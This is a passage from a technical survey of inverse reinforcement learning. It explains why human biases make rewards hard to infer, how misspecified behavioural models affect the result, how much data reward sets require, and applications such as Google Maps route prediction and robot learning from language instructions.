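| SCIRL | Enough to calculate the demonstrator's feature totals | Linear reward |
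| Classification and regression | Recorded next states | A known reward in each state |
| IQ-Learn, offline | Recorded next states | A penalty on rewards |
| IQ-Learn, online | Practice in the environment | A penalty on rewards |
| GLADIUS | Recorded next states | A known reward in each state |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood | Practice in the environment or a simulator | Slow reward updates |
| Resets | A simulator that can start anywhere | Demonstrated states |
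| Jarboui and Perchet | A model learned from recordings | Exploratory data |

A method that infers the reward without a transition model may still need one to predict behavior. Kang and colleagues note that if only the rewards change, as when a council adds a toll, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm can compute the new policy from the old recordings. If the transitions change, as when the council rebuilds the junction, the analyst has to model where the exits now lead.

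## When people do not choose as the model assumes

Suppose an office worker walks ten minutes to a noodle shop for lunch, finds that it has closed down, and walks ten minutes back to a café next to her office. If an analyst assumes she knew about the closure, the obvious explanation for the detour is that she likes the walk. If eight out of ten newcomers to the office do the same, fitting a softmax choice model with $\beta = 1$ gives the detour a reward 1.39 higher than going straight to the café. An assistant that optimized this reward would send every newcomer on the detour.

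Softmax choice allows for mistakes but treats them as random, while people's mistakes can be systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An analyst who ignores people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take might infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. An analyst who thinks the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant given that reward might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

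### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone cannot determine both her biases and her reward. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. A planner $p$ and a reward $r$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(r) = \pi$. Any reward can explain $\pi$ when paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.

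The table gives five explanations of the same driver, who always takes the motorway to work.

| Planner | Reward | What this says about her |
|---|---|---|
| Plans fairly well | $r$, her true reward | She wants to save time |
| Always outputs her actual policy | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every action she takes, 0 for the rest | She likes every turn for its own sake |
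| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every action she takes, 0 for the rest | She hates every turn she makes |
| Plans as in the first row, after reversing the sign of the reward | $-r$ | She wants to waste time and fails at it |

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. In every explanation, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The explanations in the second, third and fourth rows add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to as simple as possible. The explanation in the last row is the true one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the true one. This holds for any programming language that can express these operations briefly.

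Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor a wrong one. Their argument is informal. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account of human planning would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish the true reward from its negative.

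Observing the driver on more roads can help rule out some of these explanations. If the council rebuilds a junction and she changes her exit, the third row fails, unless the analyst defines the state to include the whole road layout. The last row never fails, because its two minus signs cancel on every road network. It is also the most dangerous explanation, since an assistant that maximised $-r$ would produce the worst possible result for her. Choosing a cautious policy offers little protection, because if the reward could be anything, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

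### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must make assumptions about what people want or how well they plan, which cannot be learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions. The practical question is how weak these assumptions can be.

Sometimes the analyst knows a person's goal. A taxi driver with a passenger, for example, is trying to reach the address the passenger gave her. The analyst can learn how she plans from trips like this, then use that to infer her goals on her days off. Shah and colleagues point out that this requires her to plan the same way in both settings, which is a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different areas of life.

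The analyst can instead assume that people do reasonably well by their own standards. This is weaker than assuming optimal or softmax choice, but it still rules out the interpretation that the driver wants to waste time and always fails.

Evidence other than choices, such as what people say, can also help. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model that predicts her smoking perfectly may still be wrong about what she values, and asking her could reveal the error. But what people say also needs interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of survey questions changes how people describe their values.

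A more ambitious proposal treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power, so the analyst could derive the planner from first principles. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also reject its assumption that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Which errors a model tolerates

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong one can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the three standard models. Let $f$ be the model that the analyst assumes and $g$ the rule that the person really follows, both in the same environment. With unlimited data, the analyst ends up with a reward $\hat r$ that satisfies

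$$f(\hat r) = g(r).$$

The model $f$ tolerates the error $g$ if every inferred reward $\hat r$ is equivalent to the true reward $r$. Tolerance also requires that $f$ would give an equivalent reward if there were no error, and that $g$ never produces a policy that is impossible under $f$. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

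| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the optimal policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Softmax over ordinary action values | Any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Soft Bellman equations | A set with no simple description, which includes a wrong weight on entropy | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

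Suppose three roads are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a driver, and she takes them on 50%, 20% and 30% of her trips. With these rewards, softmax choice can't produce those frequencies for any value of $\beta$. An analyst who assumes softmax choice will still identify the best road, but he will rank the worst road above the middle one. If she had taken the middle road most often, perhaps out of habit, he would have mistaken it for the best. He would make the same mistake about the smoker, whose most frequent choice is the one she regrets.

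Mistaking one softmax model for the other also leads to errors. In the earlier example of a bridge with one onward road and a tunnel with two, suppose the bridge route is worth 0.1 more than either tunnel route. A driver who follows the soft Bellman equations takes the tunnel on 64% of her trips because it leaves more options open. An analyst who assumes softmax over ordinary action values wrongly infers that the tunnel is better.

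Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are worse, because none of the standard models tolerates them. Suppose a driver with $\gamma = 0.5$ takes exit $a$, which leads to road X, on 73% of her trips, while exit $b$ and its road have zero reward. An analyst who wrongly assumes $\gamma = 1$ could infer a reward of −2 for exit $a$ and 3 for road X. These add up to 1, which predicts the 73% exactly under a Boltzmann model with temperature 1. But at her real discount factor they add up to −0.5, so exit $b$ would be better under this reward. A theorem rules out tolerance of a wrong discount factor for any behavioural model whose policies do not change under potential shaping, unless actions have no effect on the next state. A similar result rules out tolerance of wrong transition probabilities for any model that is insensitive to how rewards are spread over an action's possible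 next states.

Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting quite surprising, since researchers usually choose $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily. But it is a worst-case result that requires exactly the right optimal policies. They expect that a nearly correct $\gamma$ will usually give a similar ranking of policies, but leave this for later work. Tolerance also does not cover new environments or what happens with only a few trips.

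An empirical study from 2021, cited by Skalse and Abate (2024), tested many models from behavioural psychology. It found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. This is a good reason to try to model people better.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues add two human weaknesses to the behavioural model. One is false belief: the person plans with her own probabilities for which shops are open and updates them when she sees a shop. The other is inconsistency over time. Instead of multiplying a reward at delay $d$ by $\gamma^d$, she multiplies it by

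$$\frac{1}{1+kd},$$

where $k$ measures her impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting, and it can reverse her preferences as a reward gets closer. With $k = 1$, she would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days. A month later, she takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow.

Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 8 and a doughnut at 5. She is five steps from a doughnut shop, and the café is one step beyond it. From her starting point the café is worth $8/7 = 1.14$ and the doughnut $5/6 = 0.83$, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the café $8/2 = 4$, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee this. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own weakness. She takes a longer, seven-step route to the café that avoids the shop. At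 the start, the meal by this route is worth $8/8 = 1$ to her.

Their algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness in choice and type of planner, and uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of each combination given the observed route. Beth may have taken her detour to avoid temptation, because she chooses very randomly, or because she was heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. The posterior includes all three explanations and shows how preferences and beliefs depend on each other, since a false belief explains the detour only if she likes noodles.

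In one test, an agent chose the doughnut shop in two episodes and the café in one, where it took the longer route. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, while the full model assigned a 59% probability to it preferring the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54%, plus or minus 7 points, inferred that the agent preferred the café. They count this as agreement with their model, but the result is also consistent with an even split.

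Their other experiments provide better support. In one, 120 people who knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had previously preferred the café rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and the three most plausible ones for each route were the same for the model as for the participants. These experiments show that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's. They can't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the agents were drawings on a grid. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

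Ratliff and Mazumdar similarly model attitudes to risk. One of their value functions comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. If a person values a gain of $y$ minutes at $\sqrt{y}$, she prefers a sure saving of 4 minutes, which is worth 2 to her, to a 50% chance of saving 9 minutes, which is worth only 1.5. If she values losses at $-\sqrt{y}$, she prefers a 50% chance of losing 9 minutes to a sure loss of 4. An analyst who assumes that she cares about average minutes might explain the first choice by a dislike of one road and the second by a liking for another.

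### Learning the bias from data

Each of these models contains a bias that psychologists had already described. Shah and colleagues investigated whether an algorithm could learn the bias instead. They represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Its structure imitates the repeated passes of value iteration, but its weights can change to reproduce systematic mistakes.

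"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tests two approaches on simulated people moving around a grid. These include naive and sophisticated time-inconsistent planners, a short-sighted planner, and planners who are overconfident or underconfident that their moves will succeed. Both approaches use a neural network to model how the demonstrator plans. The first uses tasks with known rewards to train the network to reproduce the demonstrator's policies. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks, by gradient descent, until the network outputs the policies observed there. The second approach has no known rewards, so it first trains the network towards optimal planning, then trains the network and the rewards together. Without the first step, the algorithm could learn the negative of the true reward and a planner that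 minimises it.

Learning the planner could lead to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, and the second approach was more robust to different kinds of demonstrator. But in both approaches the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting losses were much larger than the gains from learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine flexible learning with what psychologists know about human biases. Their experiments used the neural planners of 2019, so a more accurate planner might make learning the bias worthwhile. Learning the bias would still require known rewards or an assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal.

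### Options that the person did not have

An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a lorry is too tall for a tunnel and the analyst doesn't know this, he will infer that its driver dislikes the tunnel. Missing an option that the driver did have can be harmless. If the analyst overlooks a muddy track that the driver rejected, he learns nothing about the track but may still rank the other roads correctly.

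Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, compared mismatches between the options a person really has and the options a robot assumes they have. Some mismatches were particularly harmful, while under certain conditions the expected loss was zero. They suggest designing the robot's assumed options so that likely mistakes do little damage, and having the robot check with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. They mostly drew the sets of options at random, so the study doesn't show which mismatches are common in practice.

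### Demonstrators who are still learning

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while she is still learning what she likes. The observer sees her choices but not the rewards she receives.

One of their models assumes only that she is a no-regret learner. If $a^*$ is the best action for her and $a_t$ is what she does at time $t$, then

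$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r(a^*) - r(a_t)\right] \le F(T), \qquad \frac{F(T)}{T} \to 0,$$

so her average loss per choice disappears over time. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by predicting that her last action is her favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, his total loss is at most $F(T) + 1$. But he may never learn anything else about her preferences. If a woman watches only thrillers, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally. Both make her a no-regret learner, so no algorithm can guarantee the right answer.

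The other model assumes softmax choice with a known $\beta$, based on estimates of her own rewards that become accurate over time. The observer can then use the share $\hat p(a)$ of all her choices so far that went to action $a$:

$$\hat r(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \hat p(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_b \log \hat p(b)\right].$$

If she has watched 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% dramas, then with $\beta = 1$ the inferred rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments matter less as she watches more films. If she spread her first 100 films evenly over the three genres and chose the next 900 in the 60/30/10 split, 57% of all 1,000 films would be thrillers.

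Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in her own estimates grows like $\sqrt{T}$, then the observer's total error grows only like $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so his average error goes to zero. The bound divides by the probability of her rarest action, so it is weak when she rarely takes some action. They prove a similar result for action values in problems with many states. It is still a conjecture that an observer can also predict her final choice probabilities with a comparable guarantee. Neither model covers someone who never discovers her mistake, or Alice if she gives in every day.

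### Doing better than every demonstrator

Ranked demonstrations offer a way to learn from people who are not very good at a task. Someone orders the recordings from worst to best, and the algorithm looks for a reward under which better recordings have higher totals. A standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$ is

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\exp R_\theta(\tau_i) + \exp R_\theta(\tau_j)}.$$

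T-REX, a method that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations. If three trips took 40, 35 and 30 minutes and the shortest is ranked highest, T-REX can learn to give longer trips less reward and plan a 25-minute trip that nobody demonstrated. Maximum-entropy IRL would instead try to match the average of 35 minutes. The quality of T-REX's extrapolation depends on the inferred reward. If the faster trips were also noisier, T-REX might learn to reward noise. Its successor, D-REX, produces the rankings automatically.

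Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that the theory behind ranking guarantees an improvement over the demonstrators but does not guarantee recovering the right rewards. Ranking also needs some demonstrators to be better than others. Suppose a route has two shortcuts that each save 5 minutes, and one driver knows only the first while another knows only the second. The drivers are equally good, so neither can be ranked above the other. Each shortcut appears in half of the pooled recordings, so a softmax choice model gives it an estimated value of zero.

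Their method asks instead for an upper bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible policy. It keeps the rewards that respect every bound,

$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{ r : \max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k \right\},$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$. In the example, both bounds are 5 minutes. A reward that is zero everywhere also respects them, so the method fixes the overall scale of the rewards. It then picks the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy. If the baseline is a driver who uses neither shortcut, this reward makes each shortcut worth 5 minutes. The best policy takes both, which neither driver did.

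Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the rewards in $\mathcal{R}$, provided the bounds are high enough to keep the correct rewards in the set. First, if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and has a small average bound, then the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$. The second guarantee can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Consider a wrong reward under which the truly optimal policy loses more than $\delta$. If demonstrator $k$ does worse than that policy by more than $\varepsilon_k - \delta$ under the same reward, the demonstrator's total loss exceeds the bound $\varepsilon_k$, so the reward is excluded. If the demonstrators are varied enough to exclude every such reward, the optimal policy loses at most $\delta$ under any reward that remains.

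They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The table shows how much value the truly optimal policy loses under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on each demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Adding demonstrators hardly improved maximum entropy's results, because it fitted the pooled behaviour of people who missed almost every portal. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, so that the twentieth was optimal, the final losses were 0.002 and 0.330.

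The weak point is the bounds, because to know that a driver loses at most 5 minutes, someone must already know that minutes matter and what the best route is. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. That check needs a measure of good performance, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

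### Can behaviour reveal what people value?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an algorithm cannot infer values from behaviour alone, however much it observes. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Economists who infer preferences from choices avoid the problem by assuming rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this assumption is often a reasonable approximation, but object that a person who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

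Evans and colleagues, on the other hand, note that people infer each other's preferences every day, and assume that they do it well in simple, familiar situations. Anyone who sees Alice hesitate outside the doughnut shop can guess why. If people can do this, an algorithm with similar assumptions should be able to do it too. All learning from data needs some assumptions, so needing them here is no special reason for pessimism. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. They say that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and hope that a few modest ones will be enough.

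The disagreement is therefore about how far anyone can trust those assumptions. In most sciences, a bad assumption eventually leads to a wrong prediction, but a reward and a planner with both signs reversed never do, so the analyst has to reject them on other grounds. That is easy here, because nobody believes that people consistently pursue the opposite of what they want, but it is harder where people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument.

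For a task with a clear purpose, such as driving to an address, the shared assumptions seem good enough, and an analyst can check them by asking the driver where she was going. Alice's lunch is a harder case. Evans and colleagues treat her values before discounting as her real preferences, so they conclude that she prefers the café. Someone else could say she really wants the doughnut when she is standing in front of it, and that her earlier plan was the mistake. Both accounts predict the same lunches, but an assistant that accepted the first would steer her away from the shop, while one that accepted the second would take her there.

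## Measured accuracy, data needs and large applications

Recording more of Alice's lunches would not show whether she prefers the café, because both accounts of her behaviour predict the same lunches. Whether a test reveals a wrong reward depends on what it measures and where. An analyst can check predicted choices, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward, the distance between that reward and the true one, or behaviour in a changed environment.

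### Predicted choices

The easiest test is to hold back some of the recorded trips and predict them. Counting correct predictions ignores how confident the model was. Suppose a driver takes the fast road on 80% of her trips. A model that gives this road a probability of 51% and a model that gives it 99% are both right on 80% of trips. Their average log losses are 0.68 and 0.93, while a model that gives it 80% has a lower loss of 0.50. Forecasting traffic requires accurate probabilities, though recommending a route may require only the top choice.

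### Value lost under the true reward

Let $M'$ be the environment where the test takes place, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy there under the inferred reward $\hat r$. The value loss is

$$\text{Loss}(\hat r) = V^{*}_{r,M'}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_{r,M'}(s_0),$$

where both values use the true reward $r$. If $M'$ is the environment of the demonstrations, this measures imitation. If the transitions have changed, it measures transfer. At the junction with exits to roads X and Y, the reward that credits exit $a$ instead of road X loses nothing before the council rebuilds the junction. Afterwards it sends the driver down road Y, which is worth 1 to her, when she could have had 2.

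If $\hat r$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same amount that Syed and Schapire's bound adds for missing features. But a large error in the reward can be harmless, for example when every reward is ten times too large.

A high loss after retraining can result from poor training as well as from a poor learned reward. It therefore helps to retrain on the true reward too, for comparison, as Fu and colleagues did in the disabled-ant test.

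### Distance between rewards

A useful distance between rewards should ignore changes that don't matter. Skalse and co-authors proposed a family of such distances, called STARC metrics, in 2023. One version fixes a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as choosing every action equally often, and calculates how much better or worse each action is than that policy's average:

$$A_r(s,a) = Q^{\pi_0}_r(s,a) - V^{\pi_0}_r(s), \qquad d(r,\hat r) = \frac12\left\lVert \frac{A_r}{\lVert A_r\rVert} - \frac{A_{\hat r}}{\lVert A_{\hat r}\rVert}\right\rVert_2.$$

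Potential shaping changes $Q$ and $V$ by the same amount in each state, so subtracting one from the other cancels the change. The division removes the scale. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

At the old junction, the true reward and the shaped reward both give $A = 0.5$ for exit $a$ and $-0.5$ for exit $b$, so the distance between them is 0. After the junction is rebuilt, the true reward gives $-0.5$ and $0.5$ while the shaped reward still gives $0.5$ and $-0.5$, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. An older distance, EPIC, compares rewards over a chosen distribution of states, actions and next states. It does not use transition probabilities, and the distribution may include combinations that can't occur.

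The shaped reward therefore passes every test at the old junction. Good imitation, however precisely measured, cannot establish that a reward is right. Nobody knows a real driver's true reward, so the best available test is usually whether the inferred reward predicts what she does after something changes.

### How much data the feasible set needs

Theorists have asked how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the whole feasible reward set, which avoids favouring any one method of choosing from it. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, study how errors in the estimated policy and transitions carry over to the set. For an optimal demonstrator, every feasible reward has the form

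$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state. The penalty $\zeta$ is zero for actions that she takes and zero or more for the rest. If the analyst uses an estimate $\hat p$ of the transitions and an estimate of her policy, then for every feasible reward $r$ the estimated set contains some $\hat r$ with

$$|r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)| \le \mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a) + \gamma\left|\sum_{s'}\left(p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\right)V(s')\right|.$$

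The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}$ is 1 if the analyst thinks the demonstrator takes an action that she never takes. If she takes the same exit every time she reaches a given junction, and the analyst can ask her about any junction, 100 questions remove this error for 100 junctions. Most of the data then goes into learning where the exits lead.

Suppose a task has $H$ steps and rewards of at most 1. Values can then be as large as $H$, so estimating an average next value to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations. The analyst has to do this for every state, action and time step, and accurately enough for all possible functions $V$ at once. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of

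$$\frac{H^3 |S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}\left(|S| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

observations to succeed with probability $1-\delta$. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 junctions with four exits, 10 steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 4 billion, leaving out constants. Halving the error multiplies the number by four, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. An analyst who already has an accurate road map needs none of these observations, which partly explains why route choice suits IRL so well.

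The guarantee requires every correct reward to have a close match in the estimated set, and every estimated reward to have one in the correct set. Without the second requirement, an algorithm could meet the guarantee by returning all possible rewards. Metelli and colleagues measure closeness by the optimal action values in the environment where the analyst will use the reward. They prove that an error of $\eta$ in those values reduces the true value by at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$.

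For transfer, they also assume that any reward that fits the demonstrations in the old environment would fit the demonstrator's behaviour in the new one. They consider this assumption unavoidable when the only evidence is which actions are optimal in a single environment. The rebuilt junction violates it.

The dependence on $|S|$ is a serious problem when the states are camera images. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study problems whose transitions are linear in known features, and show that even this structure is not enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently. They propose the easier task of estimating how much value the demonstrator loses under a given reward. The amount of data this requires depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

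### When nobody can collect more data

The results above apply when the learner can choose what to observe. With only recordings, the learner depends on where the demonstrators went. If one trip in 1,000 uses the coast road, it takes about a million trips to see that road used 1,000 times, and if no trip uses it, the recordings don't show where it leads. A sensible guarantee therefore can't cover every state. Lazzati and Metelli, for example, require a reward to explain the demonstrator's choices only in the states she reaches.

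Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give algorithms for both settings, with data needs and running time that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their offline algorithm lowers its estimates where the recordings are sparse, as Jarboui and Perchet's planner does, an approach known as pessimism. They prove that the algorithms need close to the minimum amount of data, and that the rewards transfer to environments sufficiently similar to the original. On this evidence, IRL does not need vastly more data than ordinary reinforcement learning, provided the analyst accepts a set of rewards as the answer.

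### Google Maps

The largest published application, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), tests route prediction. Its 200 million states are road segments, and each action is a turn from one segment onto another. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million more, from different dates in the same two weeks. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 segments.

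Because the same reward applies to every destination, Google can store one score for each road segment and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

Several changes made the road network manageable:

- **Regions.** They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel.
- **A smaller graph.** They merged segments that had only one exit into the next segment, and split junctions with unusually many exits. In one test this made training 2.7 times faster and left accuracy almost unchanged.
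- **A better starting point.** Maximum-entropy IRL normally works outwards from the destination, one step per pass. They started instead from the value of the best route from every segment, which an ordinary route planner finds quickly. This saved 16% of the training time.
- **A limited horizon.** Their new algorithm, RHIP, uses softmax choice for the next $H$ steps and assumes the best route after that. With $H = 0$ it becomes a form of maximum margin planning, with $H = 1$ it becomes softmax choice over ordinary action values, and with no limit it becomes maximum entropy.

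A horizon of 10 steps gave the best routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many nearby alternatives but plan the rest of the trip only roughly.

They also found that maximum entropy without discounting can produce an infinite loss. Suppose every segment has three exits and a reward of −1. Each extra step triples the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Since $3 \times 0.37 = 1.10$, the total weight of routes of a given length grows with that length, so the sum over all routes is infinite, and so is the loss. With a reward of −1.2, the factor is 0.90 and the sum is finite. They avoided the problem by choosing starting values and step sizes carefully.

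"Route quality" in the headline result means the share of test trips for which the model's best route exactly matches the driver's. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and covers only nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data were not available. The overlap between predicted and actual routes, a more lenient measure, rose less for driving worldwide, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

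The table shows exact matches for driving in the nine areas. The fastest route scored 40.3% there and the hand-tuned baseline 42.7%.

| Method | Linear reward | One parameter per segment | Neural network plus one parameter per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Softmax over ordinary action values | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
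| RHIP | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The form of the reward mattered much more than the choice among the three probabilistic methods. RHIP led the next-best method by 0.23 percentage points (p = 0.051), and by 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both leads statistically significant, but neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold.

The two ways of scoring predictions also gave conflicting results. When RHIP's reward changed from linear to one parameter per segment, exact matches rose by almost four points, but the negative log-likelihood worsened from 3.9 to 26.7. The model's top-ranked route was correct more often, but the model assigned very low probabilities to many of the routes drivers took. Adding the neural network reduced the negative log-likelihood to 2.9.

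Most of the 360 million parameters are these separate scores for individual segments, which can correct map errors as well as describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The model compensated by learning a higher reward for that segment. This improves today's routes, but if someone corrected the map and kept the reward, the model would favour the road too much. A segment's score also can't transfer to a new road, and accuracy fell when the researchers applied a region's model elsewhere.

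The trips came from people using Google's navigation, so they probably reflect its advice as well as the drivers' own preferences. The study is strong evidence that IRL can predict routes on a known network at enormous scale. It did not test whether the rewards match what drivers value or how well the method predicts routes after the roads change.

### Driving the car itself

Choosing how to move through traffic is harder than choosing a route, because other drivers react. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh and co-authors used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function from more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Their planner generates many short trajectories, discards those that fail a safety check and follows the one with the highest learned reward. It drove a car through heavy traffic on the Las Vegas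 Strip, handling cars that cut in or braked suddenly.

This tests a whole system on real roads, which few IRL studies attempt. But the proposals and the safety check also rule out bad options, so the car's success is weaker evidence of a good reward than it might seem. A mediocre reward can look good if every remaining option is acceptable.

### Telling a robot what matters

When a person guides a robot arm around a laptop, the robot can't tell whether she cares about the laptop, the table or the shape of the path. Millions of trips help Google's model with this kind of ambiguity, but a robot's owner will not provide millions of demonstrations. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use her words instead. A large language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or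 irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\left|r_\theta(s^{(j)} \mid u) - r_\theta(s \mid u)\right|\right],$$

where $L_{\text{IRL}}$ is the maximum-entropy loss, $u$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to its $j$-th number. If moving the table changes the reward when the instruction is only about the laptop, the model pays a penalty. The language model thus supplies the regulariser. Because the penalty is soft, strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark. Deleting the irrelevant numbers altogether worked poorly when the marks came from the language model.

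When an instruction is vague, another language model completes it by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. If the arm bends away from the table, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". The completed instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. Completing the instructions also raised the share of marked numbers that were actually relevant from 53% to 71%. The share was 79% for instructions that were clear from the start.

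In simulation, the arm carried a mug past a person, a laptop and a table. The researchers built 242 artificial preferences by making each of five features good, bad or irrelevant, and checked how often the learned reward scored the better of two trajectories higher. An earlier language-conditioned method without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

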